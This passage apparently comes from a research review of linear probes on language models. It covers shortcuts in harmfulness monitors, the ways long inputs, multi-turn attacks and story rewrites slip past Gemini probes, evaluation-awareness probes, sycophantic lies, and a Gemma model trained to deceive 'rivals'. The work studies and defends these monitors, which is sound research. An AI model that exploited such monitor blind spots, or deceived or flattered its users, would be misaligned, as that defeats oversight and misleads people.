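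The naive Bayes result doesn't show which of the two the probes were doing, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a weapon, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should have classified the edited prompts as harmless. For Gemma 3 4B, with Alpaca as the harmless training data, the probes did so for only 24.4% of the edited AdvBench prompts and 8.0% of those from another dataset, JailbreakBench. No combination of model and datasets exceeded 37%.

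GPT-4o then reworded the edited prompts so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. Accuracy on the AdvBench prompts rose to 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B, 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns, the typical phrasing of requests in harmful datasets.

The errors on the edited prompts are good evidence for this, but the recovery after rewording is weaker. The probes in the table classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, even harmful ones, so rewording may have helped only by making the prompts unfamiliar. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would separate the two explanations, because a probe for harm should still flag them.

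Wang and colleagues also found that the probes reacted to trigger words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests with alarming vocabulary in XSTest, a set of test prompts.

### Recognising the dataset

Probes learn such patterns partly because many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, harmful requests and attacks on models. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

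Fomin then converted the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features that are meant to be easier to interpret. A classifier could tell from these features which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. To find the features that worked as shortcuts, Fomin computed a retention score for each:

r = the smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out)/(weight with all datasets)

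Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in a harmfulness classifier trained on all the datasets. If the weight stays near 2 whichever dataset is left out of training, r is near 1. If it falls to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, r is 0.1, and the feature was mostly helping with that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap.

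The drop Fomin reports is much smaller than the collapse in Wang and colleagues' table. Fomin uses AUROC, which is unaffected by a misplaced cut-off, and the probes were trained on many more datasets.

### A harmful request in a long document

Probes can also fail on new inputs without having learned a shortcut. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, which they made by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code.

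| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so a probe with a cut-off of 0 catches the request. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.989, so the probe misses it. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but the rest of a very long input can still dilute the signal.

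MultiMax probes avoid dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores. But false alarms become more likely on longer inputs, which give more chances for a harmless token to score too high. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for a million. For further experiments, the researchers selected a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

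The selected probe was trained without any long inputs, so the activations must already have contained a usable signal that the averaging probe lost. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such attacks, and 42.46% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text itself, missed 13.51% and 20.65% respectively, so both kinds are hard to detect even without a probe. Using the probe for most cases and Flash for the roughly 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

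### Crossing format with content

To tell a shortcut from the intended role, researchers need inputs for which the two would produce different results. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used such inputs to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Earlier probes for it had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova combined each format with each purpose to get four kinds of prompt, and trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained only on the first and third rows of the table below, with prompt lengths matched, and the paired probe was trained on all four.

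| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe: "evaluation" | Paired probe: "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from a dialogue test | Evaluation | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Ordinary use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

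The standard probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly and had hardly any relation to the purpose. When user messages were rewritten in academic language without the benchmark layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as ordinary use, so it wasn't reacting to a formal tone.

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. All its examples of ordinary use, in both formats, came from one collection of user messages, while its examples of evaluation prompts came from other sources. The prompts used to test the probe came from the same sources, so it could have learned to recognise the collection, as Fomin's dataset classifier did. It also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both are sets of evaluation prompts. This result isn't decisive, because a harmful request on its own gives little sign of being a test. A stronger check would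 use new sources for all four kinds of prompt.

Wang and colleagues' edited prompts supplied one of the two missing combinations for harm: harmless content phrased like the prompts in a harmful dataset. The other is harmful content phrased like typical harmless prompts.

### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

Crossing works only for a shortcut that researchers have already thought of. A text-only baseline covers many shortcuts at once. Researchers train a classifier on the wording of the same examples, without access to the model, and check whether the probe does better. Wang and colleagues used Naive Bayes as this baseline, but only on familiar datasets. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word-frequency classifiers do especially well when the same distinctive keywords occur in the training and test data, and much worse when researchers hold those keywords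 out. Comparing the probe and the text-only classifier on a new dataset is therefore more informative.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, made this comparison for Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means truth probes on two LLaMA-2 models. The text-only classifiers used words, word pairs and short sequences of characters. Garg calls their score the floor and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

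share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor)/(1 − floor)

| Training statements | Test statements | Text-only accuracy | Probe accuracy, 13B | Probe accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
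| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probe clearly outperforms the text-only classifier, which scores at about chance. The probe closes (0.97 − 0.49)/0.51, or 94%, of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score. Whatever the probe learned from number comparisons also applies to translations, which share almost no words with those comparisons.

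In the last row, the text-only classifier gets every statement wrong. A "larger than" statement that begins with a high number is usually true, while a "smaller than" statement that begins with one is usually false, so a cue learned from the first kind usually gives the wrong answer on the second. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe is wrong 93% of the time, which would be expected if it had learned much the same cue. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe is barely better than guessing. Training on both kinds of comparison removes the cue, because statements that begin with a high number are then true only about half the time. This is the same remedy as training on affirmative and negated statements together.

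Garg also shows that the familiar datasets are of little use here, because a probe can hardly outperform the text-only classifier on them. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of number comparison, its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99.

A probe that is no more accurate than a text-only classifier may still be reading a representation in the model. Garg examined probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, whose accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98 was about the same as that of text-only classifiers. But language models had written the conversations to display these attributes, so the text alone revealed them, and the similar accuracy doesn't show whether the model had also formed a representation of the user.

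Outperforming the text-only classifier also means less if that classifier is weak. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used a stronger one to test harmfulness probes on 15 models. They trained the probes and the classifier on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, then tested them on prompts with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests in slang or with a persuasive justification, and others were harmless instructions with one or two alarming words.

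A linear probe at the end of the user's request had a median AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.75 for a classifier based on word counts. But a classifier using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a small separate text model produces to summarise meaning) scored 0.794. The probe had learned more than vocabulary, but little beyond what a general-purpose summary of the text provided. Its clearest advantage was on the requests with persuasive justifications, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's.

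### Shortcuts that involve meaning

Testing a probe across formats or comparing it with wording cannot rule out a shortcut based on what the text means. For example, the probe might detect dangerous topics rather than harm, even though someone can ask a legitimate question about almost any of them. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. One contrast is between adapting a malicious program to attack someone and analysing it in an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

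Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on five models, using AdvBench and Alpaca. Their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on broad tests of harmful against harmless prompts, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. With the cut-off from the original data, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

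These probes seem to have detected mainly whether the topic was risky and, to a lesser extent, what the user wanted to do. Wording cannot explain their results, because text-only classifiers trained on the same data scored only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs. Trigger words don't explain them either, since the same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes did.

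Suppose such a probe gives a harmful hacking request a score of 9 and its harmless counterpart 8, and gives a harmful fraud request 6 and its harmless counterpart 5. The harmful request scores higher within each pair, as it did in 83% to 93% of Schwarz's pairs. But any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless hacking request.

When Schwarz trained probes on the pairs themselves, their AUROC on held-out pairs rose to 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models tested, so the activations contained the distinction. However, text-only classifiers trained on pairs also reached 0.865 to 0.955, which means part of the distinction was visible in how the language models had phrased the two kinds of request.

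Refusal is another possible shortcut, since models refuse many harmful requests and few harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the user's request cluster by whether it is harmful, while activations just before the reply cluster by whether the model will refuse. A probe at the later position could therefore seem to detect harm when it is detecting whether the model will refuse.

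Mishra and colleagues tested this by comparing models that disagree. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They computed the AUROC with which A's harm score picks out the prompts A refused, did the same for B, and combined the two:

Π = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

If the score depends only on the prompt and is the same for both models, any ranking that raises the AUROC for A's refusals lowers the AUROC for B's by the same amount, so the two add up to 1 and Π is 0. If each model's score follows that model's own decisions, both AUROCs exceed 0.5. For example, AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.6 give a Π of 0.3.

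They applied this test to Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Π was 0.04 for the reading at the end of the request, 0.23 for the reading just before the reply, and 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. The low Π at the end of the request does not prove that this reading tracks harm, because all the models might share a tendency to refuse certain topics.

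The later reading looked more useful. It caught 44% of the harmful reworded prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms. Some of that gain came from replies that hedged or declined in words the researchers' automatic search for refusals missed. To the extent that the monitor detects the decision to refuse, it will fail on harmful requests the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones developers most need it to catch.

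## When a probe fails on new inputs, is the fault in the probe or in the model?

When a probe works on one kind of input and fails on another, the fault could be in the probe or in the model. The model may have a general state that tracks truth on both kinds of input, but the probe may have found only part of it. Training on more varied data should fix such a probe. Or the model may have only local states, each tracking truth on one kind of input, in which case none of them meets the uniformity condition for belief.

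### Why testing datasets in pairs cannot settle it

Researchers often look for a general state by training a probe on dataset A and testing it on dataset B. Suppose activations have two entries, and true statements average (2, −1) in A and (1, 2) in B, while false statements average (−2, 1) in A and (−1, −2) in B. A difference-of-means probe trained on A has weights proportional to (2, −1). In B, it gives true statements an average score of 2 − 2 = 0, the same as false ones, so it can't separate them. But the first entry is, on average, positive for true statements and negative for false ones in both datasets, so a probe that used only that entry would work on both.

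Another model might seem to keep separate records, with true statements at (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Here too, a probe trained on A can't tell true statements from false ones in B, but a single probe can work on both, this time by adding the two entries. The two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale, so these averages can't show whether the model has one record of truth or two.

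Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for local states in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Their correctness probes, trained on seven question-answering datasets, transferred well among three datasets of general factual questions, but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and this similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer. They conclude that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

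### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and local truth directions exist side by side in the same model, along with directions that work for some domains and not others. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of them. To test this, they collected true and false statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example |
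|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest controls, the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement. Some switches may have been sincere deference to an expert, and Llama 3.3 70B switched less often when it had been confident. But the results were similar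 when the researchers kept only cases where the model's original answer was correct.

The expectation-inverted lies use Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with the model told to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the true statements are labelled as the lies.

On Llama 3.3 70B, probes tested on their own domain had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five truth types transferred well to the others (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example) but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. A single probe trained on all the domains, including three existing honesty tests, did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

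Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. However, the labels for the expectation-inverted lies complicate that inference. The joint probe has to classify a true statement as honest after an ordinary request and as a lie after the dishonest instruction, so it must be detecting something closer to whether the statement fits what the user expects, not literal truth.

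### When do two probes read the same thing?

Azizian and colleagues' low cosine similarities look like evidence of separate states, but Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure. Their alternative is Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

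Suppose the first entry of an activation has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.0001, and the two are uncorrelated. The scores of two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) depend almost entirely on the first entry, because the second hardly varies. The probes' Mahalanobis similarity is 3.99/4.01, or 0.995, even though their ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98 makes them seem to point in nearly opposite directions.

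The activations in Ying and colleagues' data vary along fewer than about 200 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so most of a probe's weights can change without much effect on its scores. Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity between probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This close fit is partly to be expected. If a probe trained on the target dataset ranks its statements almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores will rank them well too. The measure also needs labelled data from the target dataset to train that probe, so it can explain a failure afterwards but can't predict performance in a domain without labels. Still, the result shows that low ordinary cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that the model has separate states.

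### Removing the shared directions

To look for directions specific to one domain, Ying and colleagues removed the shared ones first. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every activation, and trained another probe on what was left. If w has length 1, the removal step is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

After five rounds, they did the same for groups of related domains. They then trained probes on each domain separately, using the remaining activations. Most of these probes still worked on their own domain but were near chance on the others. The activations therefore contain truth-related information specific to each domain, even though the original probes for the five truth types had transferred to one another almost perfectly.

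They then returned to the original activations and erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. New probes trained on the other types still classified their own domains perfectly, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. A statistical model fitted to these results gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. If that is right, neither a single general state nor a separate state for each domain describes Llama well.

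The arrangement also changes during training. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, though, the change appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly, so the choice of probe affects the finding.

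### Truth that the fitted probe gets backwards

A probe can also fail completely while the truth remains easy to read from the model's internal state. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user asks for it. The model should tell the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Two letters, newly chosen each time, stand for 0 and 1, so the model's answer isn't tied to a particular letter.

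Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes. A probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same activations and labels, so it would end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Suppose the probe scores two conversations where the bit is 1 at 0.7 and 0.2, and two where it is 0 at 0.9 and 0.6. The bit-1 conversation scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the labels swap, every pair that was wrong becomes right, and the AUROC is 0.75. The same holds for any set of scores:

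AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

An ally-trained probe that scores near 0 for truth therefore scores near-perfectly for the prescribed answer. The low truth score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it gave rivals the wrong bit every time. At the last layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. These probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. It does show that the true bit could still be decoded from that layer.

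We can't tell from the equation which property a given probe will follow. Two other models trained on the game gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth with rivals. Results also depend on whether a probe is retrained or reused. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 with rivals and a probe trained on another version scored 0.986, although both were perfect with allies.

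The experiment's main weakness is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But the model in that test deceived rivals only some of the time.

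### Can a direction be a belief if the model does not use it?

Jayabahu's successful probe direction had little influence on answers. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. When a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive rivals was pushed along it, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% when the bit was 1. Pushing along the ally-trained direction, which read the truth less accurately, moved that share between 16% and 93%.

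Ying and colleagues found a similar gap when they steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small: they multiply the odds of the correct answer by 1.05 and 0.93. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong one more. It may have done badly because it mixes factual truth with information about sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and that the model uses those instead.

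If so, the general direction is like the average reading of thermometers in ten rooms. A visitor can use the average to learn how warm the house is, but if each radiator responds only to the thermometer in its own room, the average plays no part in heating the house. *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws a similar distinction between a model knowing something and people learning something from information stored in the model.

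*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such information. When a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on its last layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time. The reverse also happens. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's count, although probes could read little about the count from those activations.

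Under Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, a direction that the model never relies on is not a belief, however well it tracks truth. But a direction that has no effect on one task may affect others. Someone who forgets a colleague's birthday while planning a meeting may still remember it when buying a card. Researchers therefore have to test a direction over a range of tasks before calling it unused, just as they do before calling it accurate.

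They also have to steer in the right direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering along a family of directions in three models:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, the direction approaches that of Δμ. When λ is small, it gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within a class. Each direction's steering effect was measured at the strength where it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount, so that no direction could show a larger effect just by disturbing the model more.

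The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), and the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means for sentiment, but had only 21% to 64% of its steering effect for truthfulness.

An example with two activation entries shows why a probe's weights can differ from the steering direction. Suppose true statements are higher than false ones by 1 on both entries, but the variance within each class is 4 on the first entry and 1 on the second. The best probe has weights (0.25, 1), with less weight on the first entry because it is noisier. Steering along those weights changes the second entry four times as much as the first, although true and false statements differ equally on both. The probe and the steering direction therefore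 differ even though they reflect the same state. Multiplying the probe's weights by the within-class covariance matrix, Σ_W, recovers the difference of means, (1, 1).

Failing to steer a model along a probe's weights is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the state. This weakens the conclusion that the model doesn't use the general truth direction, but it can't fully explain why Ying and colleagues' domain-specific directions did better, since they found those with probes too.

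Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to find which features Bürger and colleagues' truth probe for Gemma-2-9B weighted most and which most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of its answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%.

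So part of what this probe reads does influence the model. But in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The shared features may make the model more likely to say "True" whether or not a statement is true.

### Does joint training find one state or combine several?

Training one probe on several domains together succeeds easily when there are many dimensions. If truth is linearly readable in each of ten domains, and the ten directions are not redundant, a probe can usually combine them into one direction that works in all ten. We should therefore expect good results on the training domains whether the model has one general state or ten local ones.

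Azizian and colleagues found signs of such a combination. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as one made by adding up the seven separate probes' weights. They take this as evidence that the probes' directions barely overlap. But if every probe contained the same general direction plus something local, adding them would strengthen the general part, so the result fits both explanations.

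A better check is to leave a whole domain out of training. Suppose the average true statement in each domain lies at g + s from the centre, and the average false one at the opposite point. The general part g has length 1 and is the same everywhere, while the local part s has length 2 and is at right angles to g and to every other domain's local part. In a second model, g is missing and s has length √5, so a probe trained and tested on one domain does equally well in both models. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a difference-of-means probe gets these AUROCs:

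| Number of training domains | General state: training domains | General state: held-out domain | Local states only: training domains | Local states only: held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the model has a general state, the local parts average out more as researchers add training domains, and the held-out score rises towards 0.92. If it has only local states, the score stays at chance however many domains they add. If some domains share directions and others don't, as Ying and colleagues' erasure results suggest, the score should rise sharply when researchers add a related domain and barely change when they add an unrelated one.

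Existing versions of this check give mixed results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on up to 41 datasets and tested them on three kinds of task left out of training. A difference-of-means probe on LLaMA2-7b-chat reached 70% accuracy, versus about 51% when trained on a single dataset. Adding more kinds of task helped, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Adding training data from the test datasets raised the difference-of-means probe's accuracy by only about one point, but raised a logistic regression's from 69% to 79%. This suggests that the logistic regression also learned cues specific to those datasets.

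*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports average AUROCs on three question-answering and fact-checking datasets, for probes that judge whether an answer is correct:

| Model | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on several, with the test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |

The gains in the three newer models are good evidence for a shared state, at least across these datasets. GPT-2 is smaller and not instruction-tuned, and either difference could explain why it gained so little. The averages exclude a fourth dataset, HaluEval, on which single-dataset probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. New probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. *The Confidence Manifold* concludes that the signal was present and the earlier probes had the wrong orientation, but a separate state specific to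 HaluEval would produce the same pattern.

Azizian and colleagues got a more negative result. A probe trained on six of their datasets did not perform well on the seventh, and neither did a more complex probe or the best weighted sum of the six separate probes. Their datasets ranged from biology to math word problems, so they may have had less in common than the three in the table.

Ying and colleagues' joint probe had training examples from every domain, so its success doesn't answer the question. Researchers could run the check on the same data by training a probe on the five truth types and the three honesty tests, leaving out sycophantic lies, and then holding out each of the other domains in turn. The held-out domain should differ in more than subject matter. *Rift* reports perfect transfer of a deception probe between geography, science and history, but all three used the same template,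 which the probe may have learned to recognise. Researchers should also repeat the check at several layers, since Poulis and colleagues found that the same training data could produce a probe that inverts at one layer and works at another.

A high score on held-out domains would be evidence that the model has a general state, provided that a text-only classifier did much worse. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the training domains might have been too few or too similar for features specific to each domain to average out. Researchers could add more varied domains and see whether the score rises.

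The same design can test whether the model uses the state. Researchers would average the true-minus-false differences from the training domains, steer along that average in the held-out domain, and compare the effect with steering along the held-out domain's own difference of means. If the model relies on a general state, the averaged direction should move answers towards the truth. If it relies only on domain-specific states, the averaged direction should have little effect, while the held-out domain's own direction should still work.

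## Why can't the training inputs settle which property a state represents?

A probe that works on every held-out domain may still be reading a state that represents something other than truth. Researchers can train and test probes only on settled, unambiguous statements, because those are the ones they can label. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth coincides with other properties on these statements, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. These properties fit the training labels exactly as well as truth does.

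The past offers clear examples, because we can now see where the experts were wrong. Suppose researchers in 1920 had somehow built a truth probe and labelled their statements according to the best knowledge of the day:

| Statement | Use | True | Accepted by experts in 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Rome is in Italy | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Whales are fish | Training | No | No |
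| Gold is lighter than water | Training | No | No |
| The continents have drifted apart | New | Yes | No |

Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s. The researchers could have run the probe on the last statement, but they could not have told whether a reading of "true" was a discovery or an error. If they had added the statement to the training data, they would have labelled it false and so trained the probe on expert opinion.

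Today's researchers can rule out "accepted by experts in 1920" by adding continental drift to the data, labelled as true. They can't rule out "accepted by experts today" this way unless they know of cases where today's experts are wrong. More labelled data can rule out any coincident property that the labellers can tell apart from truth, but not the property of being what the labellers would say. Tracking that property would also help a language model predict text, because the people who wrote the text had much the same opinions as the labellers.

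### Grue, quus and the disjunction problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1955 using an invented property, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports both the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, which means blue.

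"Green" isn't simpler than "grue" just because its usual definition doesn't mention a time, since which word needs a time in its definition depends on which words one starts with. Goodman showed this by defining "bleen", which swaps the two colours in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". Goodman thought that we are entitled to project "green" because people have a long record of using it in predictions, and he called such words entrenched.

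Saul Kripke's version, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns meaning. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past answers fit quus, so if you want to go on as before, you should answer 5. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so it doesn't help to reply that you learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. The emerald case is different because emeralds will turn out to be one colour or the other whatever we predict, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which function you meant.

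One reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. People are also disposed to make errors. Someone who always forgets to carry would answer 115, and on the dispositional account this person is correctly computing some other function instead of adding badly. Appealing to what people would say if they had unlimited memory and made no mistakes doesn't help, because nobody knows what a person with such a memory would do, and we can't say what counts as a mistake until we know which function the person meant.

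Kripke's point about errors still applies to models, even though their dispositions are easier to examine than a person's. Suppose a state reads "true" for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The state may represent truth and be wrong about Sydney, or it may accurately represent what many people believe. Running the model on more inputs would reveal more such readings without showing which are errors.

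Theories of mental content face a corresponding problem, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a symbol occurs in someone's mind when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. If a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night". The person was then right about the cow, and error becomes impossible. Some philosophers answer by restricting the range of causes that fix a symbol's meaning to those at work while the person was learning it.

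The disjunction problem also shows why researchers can't identify what a state represents by picking the property with the smallest misfit. Suppose a state reads "true" for every true statement and for a few popular misconceptions that make up 2% of the range. Its misfit to truth is 2%, but its misfit to "true or one of those misconceptions" is zero. Researchers can always get a perfect fit by adding the errors to the property, so to claim that the state represents truth, they have to accept some misfit and give another reason for preferring truth.

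### The direct translator and the human simulator

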